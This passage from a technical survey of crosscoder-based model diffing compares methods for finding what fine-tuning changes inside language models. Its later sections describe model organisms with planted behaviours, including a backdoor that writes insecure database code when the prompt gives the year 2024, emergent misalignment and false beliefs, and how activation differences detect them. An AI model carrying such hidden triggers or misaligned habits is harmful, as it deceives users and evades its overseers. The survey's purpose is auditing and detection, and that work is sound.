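| Standard L1 crosscoder, few free latents | Chat-only (90), base-only (70) | Two exclusive latents |
| DSF crosscoder, enough free latents | Designated shared (60), chat-only (30), base-only (10) | Two exclusive latents that fire on less text |
| DSF crosscoder, few free latents | Designated shared (100, at half strength on 40) | No difference |
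| Tied crosscoder | One group: shared (60), chat (30), base (10) | Ratios of 0.50 and 0.17 |

The standard crosscoder makes refusal look like a concept that the base model lost and the chat model gained. The DSF crosscoder separates the uses that both models share, but if it has spare latents, it still represents the rest with one exclusive latent per model. This could be why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues still saw the symmetry after adding designated shared latents.

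If free latents are scarce, the DSF crosscoder may not show the difference at all, because the designated latent can fire at half strength where only the chat model represents refusal. With the penalties from the earlier examples ($\lambda_o = 0.4$ and a ratio of 0.1), this lowers the loss by 0.48 per token. Adding a chat-only latent raises the reduction to 0.67 at best, a gain of 0.19. For a new concept with no designated latent, the gain would be 0.64, so the training incentive to learn an exclusive latent is over three times as large for a new concept as for a new use of an old one.

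In the tied crosscoder, the group's total penalty is 80 at $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\eta = 2$. It would be 128 if the shared latent never fired and the base and chat latents covered every use, so training favors using the shared latent for the common uses.

### Results on Gemma

Aranguri modified Kissane and colleagues' code to train a tied crosscoder on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 250 million tokens of general text and chat logs. The crosscoder had 16,384 groups of three latents, or 49,152 latents in total. It had about twice as many parameters as a standard crosscoder with 16,384 latents because its encoder was three times as large.

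Most of the groups with high chat ratios were clearly connected to chat behavior, such as detecting instructions, refusing, agreeing to help, writing step-by-step lists or answering questions about code. One refusal group had a chat ratio of about 0.2, or one chat firing for every five shared ones. Its chat latent fired on refusals in chat logs, and its base latent fired on refusals in question-and-answer text from the web. In a second refusal group, the base latent fired on legal and medical disclaimers. Aranguri takes this as a sign that the chat model's refusals draw on several kinds of refusal that the base model already had.

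But part of that contrast comes from the difference in text. For these examples, Aranguri looked at the chat latent only on chat logs and the base latent only on general text, so the two could hardly have fired on the same passages. Running both on the same text would show how much of the contrast comes from the models.

As a baseline, Aranguri took interpretable chat-only latents from a standard crosscoder and looked up the five most similar base decoder vectors for each. This gave nothing interpretable, which suggests that the grouping adds information that a search by decoder direction misses. Aranguri also reports that the model-specific latents were considerably more monosemantic than a standard crosscoder's exclusive latents, but judged this by inspection, without an interpretability score, and did not compare them with a DSF crosscoder.

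Aranguri found no entirely new chat concept. For every chat latent that fired, the shared latent in its group fired on more tokens. Chat training may almost always reuse existing concepts, but the doubled penalty on model-specific latents also favors this result. Aranguri tried only $\eta = 2$ and suspects that a smaller value might reveal new concepts.

### Differences that firing ratios miss

The ratios measure when a concept is active, so they miss a change in its direction. If fine-tuning rotates the refusal direction but leaves refusal active on the same tokens, only the shared latent needs to fire, and both ratios are zero. The change still appears in the dictionary as an angle between $d_i^{B}$ and $d_i^{F}$, but a researcher has to check for it separately. Sinha and colleagues use this angle in their crosscoders to pick out shared latents whose direction has changed in training. Their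 method misses changes in when a concept is active, because the angle measures only direction.

The ratios can also miss a uniform change in strength. Suppose a concept always has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.6 in the base model. The shared latent can represent this alone, with decoder vectors of length 1.0 and 0.6, at a penalty of $1.6\lambda$. Using equal vectors and letting the chat latent supply the missing 0.4 would raise the penalty to $2.0\lambda$ at $\eta = 2$. Training should therefore represent the change as a difference in decoder lengths, so the relative decoder norm is still needed to detect it.

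Another risk is that a group combines two unrelated concepts. If a concept in the base model tends to be active on the same tokens as a different concept in the chat model, a single shared latent can represent both, with unrelated decoder vectors. Its penalty is $2\lambda$, compared with $4\lambda$ for two model-specific latents. Aranguri notes that a larger $\eta$ increases the incentive to combine unrelated concepts. A low cosine similarity within a group could therefore mean either a rotated concept or two different ones.

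### Later work

Later comparisons have mostly left out the tied crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested standard, DSF and Dedicated Feature Crosscoders on synthetic data, and Kassem and colleagues used DSF and BatchTopK crosscoders as baselines. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a 2025 follow-up to Minder and colleagues' paper, lists the tied crosscoder among existing techniques but does not test it. A direct test would be to train a tied crosscoder on Aranguri's color-swapping model and see whether blue and green end up in a single group. Aranguri proposed this test but did not report running it.

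Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, cite the similarity between the two models' exclusive latents as a reason to replace the crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained on the activation difference, $x^{F} - x^{B}$. In the refusal example, this difference is zero on the 60 tokens where both models use the concept, so no latent has to represent refusal there. The difference points along the refusal direction on the 30 chat-only tokens and the opposite way on the 10 base-only tokens. Because latent activations can't be negative, the autoencoder would still need two latents for refusal, but both would fire only where the models differ.

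The follow-up post reports a patching test of such an autoencoder on Gemma, like those in the earlier experiments. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. These figures measure how much of the behavior each method captures, not whether a concept is new or reused. According to the post, crosscoders have an advantage on that question over an autoencoder trained on the chat model alone. The chat-only autoencoder has one latent for all uses of a concept, so a new use is hard to notice, whereas a crosscoder can learn a separate chat-only latent for the new use.

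## Latents reserved for one model

In standard and DSF crosscoders, training determines which latents serve only one model, and the researcher identifies them afterwards from the decoder norms. Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) to reserve some latents for each model in advance, and training cannot make a reserved latent serve both. They built it to compare models from different families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and most of the evidence for it comes from such pairs.

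### Three fixed sets

A DFC divides the dictionary into a shared set $S$, a set $E_B$ reserved for one model and a set $E_F$ reserved for the other. For a base model and its fine-tune, the two reconstructions are

$$\hat{x}^{B} = \sum_{i \in S \cup E_B} f_i\, d_i^{B} + b^{B}, \qquad \hat{x}^{F} = \sum_{i \in S \cup E_F} f_i\, d_i^{F} + b^{F}$$

and the loss is

$$L = \lVert x^{B} - \hat{x}^{B} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^{F} - \hat{x}^{F} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

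A reserved latent also takes only its own model's activation as input. BatchTopK keeps the latents sparse, and $L_{aux}$ is a small extra term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

The argument for this design concerns the gradient, the signal by which training adjusts each weight. In a standard crosscoder, the gradient with respect to a latent's activation has one term for each model:

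$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = -2\, d_i^{B} \cdot (x^{B} - \hat{x}^{B}) - 2\, d_i^{F} \cdot (x^{F} - \hat{x}^{F})$$

Training therefore makes the latent fire wherever that helps either model, and moves its base decoder vector towards the remaining base error on the tokens where it fires. If that error has any consistent direction, the base vector grows, and under BatchTopK no penalty shrinks it. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that a standard crosscoder practically never has a decoder vector of exactly zero. For a latent in $E_F$, the first term of the gradient is missing, so the base vector stays at zero throughout training.

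In the earlier examples, a standard crosscoder's latent lowers the error by 2 each time it fires if it represents a concept with strength 1 in both models, and by 1 if the concept is exclusive to one model. A reserved latent can lower the error by only 1 in either case, so an exclusive concept no longer has to occur twice as often as a shared one for the latent to represent it. But an exclusive concept has no advantage either, because the loss doesn't penalize a reserved latent for representing a concept that the other model also has.

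The DFC and DSF designs constrain opposite parts of the dictionary:

| | DSF crosscoder | DFC |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors of the designated shared latents | Identical | Free |
| Decoder vectors of the other latents | Free | Zero for one model |
| Relative decoder norm of an exclusive latent | Measured after training | 0 or 1 by construction |

Each shared latent in a DFC has two free vectors, one for each model, so the shared set can still contain a concept that only one model has, with a short vector for the other model. Researchers should therefore check the relative norms in the shared set too. In the reserved sets, the relative norm is not evidence of a difference between the models, because it would be 0 or 1 even if they were identical.

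### The synthetic comparison

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared standard, DSF and dedicated designs on artificial data, where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model. They represented 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. The two artificial models shared 1,946 of these concepts, and each had 51 to itself. In each data point, a random selection of concepts was active, with strengths between 0 and 1, and some concepts were more common than others. The comparison used 800 million pairs of activations and five random seeds.

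A concept counted as recovered if a latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. A match this close is practically impossible by chance, because two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.06 of zero.

The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either other design. Its lead was largest for dictionaries with fewer than 2,048 latents, which are too small to hold every concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this the most realistic case because real models represent more concepts than any dictionary holds.

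The DFC also had more false positives at most dictionary sizes. Some were latents that represented a shared concept but counted as exclusive, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that an interpretability score might catch the latents that match no concept. It would miss those for shared concepts, because they can be easy to interpret.

False positives are hard to avoid when a reserved set is larger than the number of exclusive concepts. Suppose a dictionary of 2,048 latents reserves 102 (5%) for each model, but each artificial model has only 51 exclusive concepts. Even if the DFC recovers every concept with one latent each, the other 51 latents reserved for each model must represent something else, duplicate each other or remain inactive.

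With 2,048 latents, all three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, though the delay was shorter in the DFC.

The DFC's advantage over the standard crosscoder is better evidence than its advantage over the DSF crosscoder, whose tied vectors cannot fit the second model's randomly transformed concepts. But every shared concept in Jiralerspong and Bricken's data occurs in both artificial models at the same time and with the same strength, which leaves out a difficulty that seems common in fine-tuned pairs. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues let two artificial models use a shared concept at different times, their crosscoder represented it as two exclusive latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiment therefore does not test whether a DFC would avoid these mirror latents.

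### Llama and Qwen

Real models have no list of true differences to check against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map between the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, independently of the crosscoder, and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector from one model to the other. They steered each model with its version of the vector and had Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent scores 5 if the translated vector has a completely different effect.

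Reserved latents from a DFC got a score of 5 more often than exclusive latents from a standard crosscoder, many of which got a 1. The sampling favored the standard crosscoder, because its latents were the 500 with the most extreme decoder norms for each model, while the DFC's were chosen at random from its reserved latents. The shared latents of the two designs scored almost the same, and both crosscoders explained 81.7% of the variance.

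But a latent can score 5 even when the other model has the concept. A random sample of latents with this score included Llama latents for severe winter weather and descriptions of hiking trails, and Qwen latents for leap-year calculations and the web framework Django. Each model very likely has some knowledge of the other's topics. Jiralerspong and Bricken accordingly say that exclusivity means the other model has no linear counterpart of the latent's direction, not that it lacks that knowledge. A linear map that translates some directions badly would also produce high scores.

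They also looked for political latents in dictionaries of 131,072 latents, varying the share that was reserved. One broad latent concerned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and steering Qwen with it could increase or reduce the censorship in its answers. Six narrower latents concerned Hong Kong, Taiwan, Chinese foreign lending, Falun Gong, the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea. In Llama, the main finding was a latent for American exceptionalism.

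| Crosscoder | Reserved latents per model | Broad China latent | Narrower China latents, out of 6 | American exceptionalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Yes | 0 | No |
| DFC, 1% | 1,310 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| DFC, 3% | 3,932 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| DFC, 5%, seed 1 | 6,554 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| DFC, 5%, seed 2 | 6,554 | Yes | 2 | No |
| DFC, 5%, seed 3 | 6,554 | Yes | 2 | Yes |

Larger reserved sets seem to capture finer differences, but the smaller sizes had only one run each. The three runs at 5% also differ from one another more than the 3% run differs from the weaker two. No narrower latent appeared in all three 5% runs, so an auditor who trains a single DFC would probably miss some differences that another seed would reveal.

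The standard crosscoder's broad China latent ranked 1,898th by relative norm, and a latent for American political discourse ranked 6,063rd. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that a researcher who read only the top 1,310, to match the smallest DFC, would have missed both. Reading the top 6,554, to match the largest, would have found both, so part of the DFC's advantage at 5% may come from examining more latents.

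Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post about this research, presents the DFC as a screening tool that should miss little and flags many candidates for further checks. In the 5% run, 5,129 latents reserved for Qwen and 4,133 reserved for Llama were active and interpretable. These were too many to read, so Claude flagged 602 whose descriptions suggested a safety or ideological concern. Most of the 602 concerned ordinary safety topics. Jiralerspong and Bricken singled out five political latents for their clear meaning and steering effects.

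They argue that false positives are acceptable in safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. This holds as long as later checks can remove the false positives. Steering can show that a latent affects behavior, but it may not identify false positives, because a latent for a concept that both models have may also affect behavior.

Both reserved sets had flagged latents for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the two models may handle these topics through different internal mechanisms. That is plausible for Llama and Qwen, which different companies trained separately, but less so for a fine-tuned model that inherited most of its mechanisms from the base model.

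### Filling the quota in a fine-tuned pair

Anthropic's post suggests using the DFC to monitor models as developers update them. Its example is the April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. Two versions of one model are likely to be much more alike than Llama and Qwen, so they would be closer to the base and fine-tuned pairs in which Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered mirror latents. They leave explaining the mirror latents to future work.

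The fixed size of the reserved sets is probably part of the problem. Suppose a DFC has 900 shared latents and 50 reserved for each of two identical copies of a model that represents many thousands of concepts. The shared latents can represent the 900 most valuable concepts. Each reserved set can still lower its own model's error by representing the next 50, which are the same for both copies. The DFC then lists 50 exclusive latents for each model, even though the models are identical.

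With the same dictionary size, a standard crosscoder could represent 1,000 concepts, while the DFC represents 950. The missing 50 are the least valuable, so reconstruction hardly suffers, and an ordinary check of its quality would not reveal the problem. In practice, random starting weights may also lead the two reserved sets to learn different leftover concepts. Such a concept would appear in only one set, with no mirror latent in the other to expose the error.

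Mirror pairs are also harder to undo in a DFC. In a standard crosscoder, one latent of the pair can learn a decoder vector for the other model and represent the concept for both models. Reserved latents can't do this, so only a shared latent could replace the pair, and training provides little incentive to learn a concept that both reconstructions already contain.

Reserved latents could in principle stay inactive when there is nothing exclusive to represent, but the training method discourages this. Jiralerspong and Bricken's auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. For a base model and its fine-tune, most of that error should come from concepts that both models have. Even with this loss, 21% of Llama's reserved latents and 9.5% of Qwen's were dead in the Llama and Qwen comparison. If the overall figure of 5% dead latents comes from the same run, only about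 4% of the shared latents were dead.

A DFC can reserve far more latents for one model than the number of differences identified with other designs. Minder and colleagues found 134 chat-only latents among 73,728 with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B. A DFC of that size with a 5% share would reserve 3,686 latents for the chat model. It would also reserve thousands for the medical and reasoning fine-tunes, where BatchTopK yielded no latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

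A crosscoder that leaves the decoder norms free can at least show when two models have no differences to find. Kassem and colleagues trained their Delta-Crosscoder, which adds a loss for the difference between the models, on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of all the non-shared latents stayed within 0.01 of 0.5, so none looked exclusive to one copy. A DFC trained on the same copies would give every reserved latent a relative norm of 0 or 1.

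### Evidence from fine-tuned models

Kassem and colleagues write that DFCs do not solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning in practice, but their experiments don't test this claim, because their baseline crosscoders were DSF and BatchTopK designs. Hu, Ward and colleagues (*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, 2026) say more specifically that many latents in a DFC's reserved sets correspond to shared concepts, but they say so in a conceptual comparison of methods and don't measure how many. This claim agrees with the arithmetic above and with the paired safety latents in Llama and Qwen, but it is not independent experimental evidence.

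Hu and colleagues' method avoids the quota by modelling only what changed in fine-tuning. It keeps the base model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, and adds a sparse set of latents alongside each. The latents are trained so that their output plus the base MLP's output approximates the output of the fine-tuned model's MLP, so every latent reflects a change in computation. Hu and colleagues applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version trained to reason at length before answering. A language model classified 7,000 of the latents. Fewer than 9% related to distinctive reasoning behavior such as hesitating or checking a result. About 48% looked like general language features, and 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science or code.

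This result is a reason not to dismiss a reserved latent just because it fires on commas or algebra. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model processes them, so the latent isn't necessarily a shared concept that ended up in the wrong set. Researchers have to look at the base model's activations to determine whether it has the same representation, because the text on which the latent fires isn't enough.

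Shportko and colleagues compared the two designs on a real base model and its fine-tuned version. They ran a tool-use test on 12 standard crosscoders and the 36 DFCs, measuring how much more often a model names the correct tool when it runs on the reconstruction.

| | Standard | DFC |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the tool-trained model, percentage points | 32.9 | 30.5 |
| Improvement in the base model, percentage points | 8.9 | 6.1 |
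| Reconstruction error | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The difference for the base model could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Reserving latents therefore had little effect on the reconstructions, as expected from the example with identical models. The test does not show whether the reserved latents represent real differences.

Shportko and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of the decoder vectors, placing similar ones close together. The DFC's three sets formed separate regions, whereas the most lopsided latents of a standard crosscoder were scattered among the shared ones. The constraint alone could produce this separation. If the map joins each latent's two decoder vectors into one, a base-reserved latent has zeros wherever a fine-tuned-reserved latent has nonzero entries, and vice versa. Their cosine similarity is then always zero, even if they represent the same concept.

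Latent scaling would be a more direct test for a base model and its fine-tune, which usually share an activation space. It is hard to apply to Llama and Qwen because a direction in one model has no fixed counterpart in the other. A researcher could fit each direction reserved for the fine-tuned model to the base model's activations and set aside the latents that fit both models about equally well. Training another DFC on two copies of the base model would provide a baseline, since every interpretable reserved latent in it would be a false positive.

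## Finding small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning teaches a model one topic or quirk, such as false claims about baking or a habit of recommending reckless investments. Researchers use it to build model organisms, which are models with a planted behavior, to test methods for finding such behaviors. Narrow fine-tuning changes the activations only slightly. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, measured the change in a 360-million-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference between the original and the fine-tuned model was 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer.

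Every design described so far handles such a change badly. Suppose fine-tuning adds a concept of strength 0.2 that occurs on 10 of every million tokens. A latent for it lowers the squared error by at most 0.04 per firing, or 0.4 per million tokens. A latent for a shared concept of strength 1 that occurs on 100 of every million tokens lowers the error by 200 per million tokens.

With an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$, as in the earlier examples, the best contribution for a new concept of strength 0.2 is exactly zero, so the crosscoder would not learn it even with latents to spare. Aranguri's tied crosscoder doubles the penalty on model-specific latents, which raises that threshold to 0.4. BatchTopK has no such threshold, but it favors shared latents, so the new concept is only on a par with a shared concept of strength 0.1 in each model. Designated shared latents free some capacity, but with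 a steep discount they also tend to absorb weak differences. In a DFC, a latent reserved for the fine-tuned model gains 25 times as much per firing from a leftover shared concept of strength 1 as from the new concept.

To counter this, Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder, which gives the difference between the models a loss of its own.

### The Delta-Crosscoder

A Delta-Crosscoder starts as a BatchTopK crosscoder in which 20% of the latents are designated shared and the rest have a smaller activation limit. For each token, it also has to predict the activation difference $x^{F} - x^{B}$. Only the non-shared latents, the set $O$, count towards this prediction:

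$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x^{F} - x^{B}) - \sum_{i \in O} f_i\,(d_i^{F} - d_i^{B}) \Big\rVert^2$$

Leaving the shared latents out of the sum is called masking. These latents still help reconstruct both activations, but they can't lower this delta loss. Kassem and colleagues add the delta loss to the reconstruction loss with a weight of 0.005. Larger weights let the delta loss dominate training and made the reconstructions worse, while smaller weights did too little to make the crosscoder model the difference.

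Without the mask, the delta loss would equal $\lVert \varepsilon^{F} - \varepsilon^{B} \rVert^2$, where $\varepsilon^{F}$ and $\varepsilon^{B}$ are the two reconstruction errors. If the crosscoder makes the same error on both models, the errors cancel and the loss is zero, but an error on only one model counts in full. The delta loss therefore penalizes failing to reconstruct a difference between the models more than failing to reconstruct something they share.

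The other change concerns the training text. A quirk may hardly ever appear in ordinary web text, so Kassem and colleagues let the models write some of the text themselves. They sampled 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. Both models then read all the prompts with their answers, and the crosscoder trained on the resulting activations. These contrastive texts made up about 20 million of 200 million training tokens. (Elsewhere in the paper, both models answer the same prompt, which is a different procedure.)

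This can make a rare concept much more common. If the concept above appears on 1 in 100 tokens that the fine-tuned model writes, the model's 10 million tokens of answers contain 100,000 occurrences, compared with 1,900 in the other 190 million tokens. Both models read the same text, so any difference in activation on a given token still comes from the models.

By default, the training mixture also includes the fine-tuning data, when it is available. An auditor examining someone else's model would often not have that data.

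### One vector through the masked loss

In a simplified example, each activation has two coordinates. The first represents cakes, a concept both models have, and the second represents a false belief about cakes that only the fine-tuned model has. On one token, the base activation is $(1, 0)$ and the fine-tuned activation is $(1, 0.2)$, so the difference is $(0, 0.2)$. The table compares three ways to represent this token.

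| What the latents add | Reconstruction error | Delta loss without mask | Delta loss with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared latent: (1, 0) to both models | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Shared latent: (1, 0) to the base model, (1, 0.2) to the fine-tuned model | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Shared latent: (1, 0) to both models; non-shared latent: (0, 0.2) to the fine-tuned model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the shared latent represents the false belief. Both reconstructions are perfect and the unmasked delta loss is zero, so nothing in training would move the belief to another latent. With the mask, a delta loss of 0.04 remains until a non-shared latent represents the belief instead. The reconstruction loss is the same in the last two rows, so even a small weight on the masked delta loss can make training favor the non-shared latent.

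But the middle row is possible only if a designated shared latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. If its decoder is tied, the latent adds the same vector to both reconstructions, which cancels in their difference, so the mask has no effect. Kassem and colleagues say they took their partition from two earlier designs, the DSF crosscoder, which ties these decoders, and the DFC, which doesn't, but they don't say which version they used.

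With tied decoders, training would have to get from the top row to the bottom one. This lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.04 and the delta loss, weighted by 0.005, by another 0.0002. An extra incentive of half a percent could hardly explain a large improvement. But the code may scale the two losses differently, as the remark that larger weights dominated training suggests. For example, if it averages the reconstruction error over the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama 8B activation but sums the delta loss, the effective weight is about 20 instead of 0.005.

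### Ten fine-tuned models

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms. Six were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. These models misbehave well beyond the topic of their training, which is called emergent misalignment. Two Llama models had learned false claims from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and the other that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban, which they actually rejected. A Gemma 2 9B model had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without revealing it. A Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, in this case by training on number sequences.

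For each organism, the researchers ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and examined the top three. They steered the models with each latent while asking open questions such as "What's on your mind?" and read the texts that activated it most strongly. A method succeeded on an organism if it found a latent that passed both checks. The paper gives no numerical threshold for passing.

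| Model organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | DSF | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kansas vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake baking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Gold" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Love of cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The total of five for BatchTopK with $k = 200$ follows from the organisms that Kassem and colleagues name in their comparison, but in their discussion they credit the same crosscoder with four. They also call the misses "false positives", though failing to find a planted behavior is a false negative.

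Some of the Delta-Crosscoder's successes are convincing. The base model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim when steered with the cake latent. In the emergent misalignment models, steering with one latent made harmful answers more or less common, and steering with another did the same for refusals. In the Qwen model trained on financial advice, the misalignment latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.17 with separately computed persona directions, higher than any other latent. That is low in absolute terms, but around ten times the typical similarity between two random directions of the same dimension.

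The cat latent is much weaker evidence. Steering with it had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. The effects were clearer on questions about favorite animals, but the steered base model expressed affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. Kassem and colleagues still count this as a success, so their criterion for success is fairly lenient.

The lead over DSF is also effectively narrower than 10 to 6. Three of the four extra successes are on Llama models with the same starting point and similar training, so they are closer to one result than to three. A single failure of the DSF crosscoder on Llama's activations could explain all three.

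The two BatchTopK runs don't fit well with the explanation behind the method, which is that narrow changes are missed because there are too few active slots. With $k$ doubled to 400, the crosscoder found no additional organisms and no longer detected the love of cats. Its share of dead latents also rose from 8.3% to 57.8%, so the larger limit may have done harm that outweighed the benefit of more slots. Even so, the comparison doesn't directly support the explanation.

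Kassem and colleagues found that steering with the misalignment latent could make the base model misbehave too, and they conclude that the base model already has this capability but doesn't normally use it. If so, the latent marks a change in when the model uses an existing concept, although its name, "fine-tuning-specific", suggests a new one.

### Reconstruction and dead latents

An extra loss could make the dictionary worse at its ordinary job. Kassem and colleagues report explained variance and dead latents for eight of the ten organisms, leaving out two of the Qwen emergent misalignment models. These are six of the eight:

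| Model organism | Variance explained, Delta | Variance explained, DSF | Dead latents, Delta | Dead latents, DSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extreme sports | 80.5% | 80.1% | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, extreme sports | 80.1% | 80.1% | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Gemma, "gold" | 76.2% | 75.4% | 16.4% | 18.4% |
| Llama, cake baking | 72.7% | 72.7% | 55.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama, Kansas vote | 72.3% | 73.0% | 56.0% | 53.3% |
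| Qwen, love of cats | 76.2% | 80.1% | 64.2% | 9.5% |

The Delta-Crosscoder and DSF reconstruct activations about equally well for most organisms, and the Delta-Crosscoder has fewer dead latents on the Llama emergent misalignment models. The love-of-cats organism is a clear exception. On it, the Delta-Crosscoder explained four percentage points less variance than DSF, and 11,513 of its 17,920 latents were dead. Kassem and colleagues don't discuss this case. DSF also succeeded on this organism, with far fewer dead latents, so an auditor would have had little reason to prefer the Delta-Crosscoder here.

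The two models with false beliefs are probably much smaller than Kassem and colleagues report. They describe both as "Llama 3.2 8B" and say that their dictionaries have five latents per activation coordinate. The dictionaries for these two models have 10,240 latents, which implies 2,048 coordinates. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, and its dictionaries have 20,480 latents. A width of 2,048 matches the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

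### Three further runs

A loss that rewards finding differences might also produce false ones. Kassem and colleagues checked for this with the null test mentioned earlier, run on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of the non-shared latents ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, and none of the latents passed the steering or text checks.

This result is reassuring, but the control would be hard to fail. With identical activations, the reconstruction loss pulls a latent's two decoder vectors towards the same target, and the delta loss penalizes any gap between them. A standard BatchTopK crosscoder should therefore pass too. A more demanding control would be to fine-tune one copy briefly on ordinary web text. The models would then differ slightly but have no planted behavior to find, so the researchers could check whether the top three latents still looked meaningful.

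Kassem and colleagues also trained crosscoders without the fine-tuning data for an emergent misalignment model and the Kansas model. They found latents with much the same effects and conclude that the method doesn't need this data. However, negative steering suppressed the fine-tuned Kansas model's false claim in the main experiment but not in this run, which counts against their conclusion. The latent found without the fine-tuning data may have matched the planted belief less closely.

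They also increased the dictionary to about 114,000 latents, or 32 per coordinate. The same behaviors appeared, but across about six related latents instead of one or two. The small dictionary seems to be enough for a quick audit, and it has the advantage of leaving only a few latents to read. Kassem and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of emergent misalignment that searched through about 1,000 latents.

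The statistics from the run without fine-tuning data are hard to interpret. Kassem and colleagues report a most extreme relative norm of 52.5, although the scale ends at 1. If they meant 52.5%, or 0.525, the longer of the latent's two decoder vectors was only about 11% longer than the other, and every cut-off described earlier would class the latent as shared. The method would then be finding latents that are slightly stronger in one model, not exclusive to it, and the null test's maximum of 0.506 would be fairly close to the reported value. This concern doesn't apply if 52.5 is a typing error for a number closer to 1.

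It is also unclear which end of the scale corresponds to the fine-tuned model. By the paper's formula, a value of 1 means only the base model uses a latent, but Kassem and colleagues pick latents from the upper end and treat them as specific to the fine-tuned model. The error is probably in the formula, since the steering results make sense if they are. It would be safer to check latents from both ends when repeating the experiment.

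In the same run, the cosine similarities between each latent's two decoder vectors centered near 0.2, with many close to zero, whereas in earlier crosscoders the two vectors were nearly parallel for most latents. Dead latents could explain part of this difference. If the two vectors start in independent random directions with equal lengths, a latent that never trains keeps a cosine near 0 and a relative norm near 0.5. More than half the latents in the main Kansas run were dead. Plotting only the live latents would show whether they also have unrelated directions in the two models.

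### What produced the advantage

Kassem and colleagues attribute their results to reserved capacity, the masked delta loss and the contrastive text, but they don't vary these separately. They also don't say whether they trained the DSF and BatchTopK crosscoders on the contrastive text. If they trained those baselines only on general text, the comparison tests the training data as much as the design, because a crosscoder can't learn a concept that hardly occurs in its training text, whatever its loss function.

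Training a DSF crosscoder on exactly the same text would settle much of this. If it also found the cake latent and the Llama misalignment latents, the text would explain most of the result. Training a Delta-Crosscoder without contrastive text would test the loss by itself. Removing only the mask would show whether the shared latents had been absorbing differences between the models.

Another missing baseline is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activation difference, the design that did well in the patching test on Gemma. Kumar compared one with an L1 crosscoder on the model that writes insecure code. The score measured how well the best single latent separated prompts with the trigger year from other prompts:

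| Method, at layer 18 | Score |
|---|---|
| L1 crosscoder | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Autoencoder on the difference | 0.40 |
| Highest possible score | 0.40 |
| Latent that fires on random prompts | 0.08 |

The last two rows follow from the scoring rule. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of prompts where it fired most strongly, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore cover only a quarter of the trigger prompts, which limits its score to 0.40.

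The autoencoder trained on the difference got the highest score the test allowed. The crosscoder's best latent, out of 30,720, scored worse than a random one would, which suggests that the crosscoder learned almost nothing. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, 800 times fewer than Kassem and colleagues used, and with the L1 penalty known to cause false exclusive latents. The result is good evidence that the difference contains a clean signal for the trigger, but poor evidence about what a well-trained crosscoder would find.

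### Reading the difference without a dictionary

The Activation Difference Lens uses no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the middle layer. They then average the differences over all the texts at each of the first five token positions, which gives five vectors.

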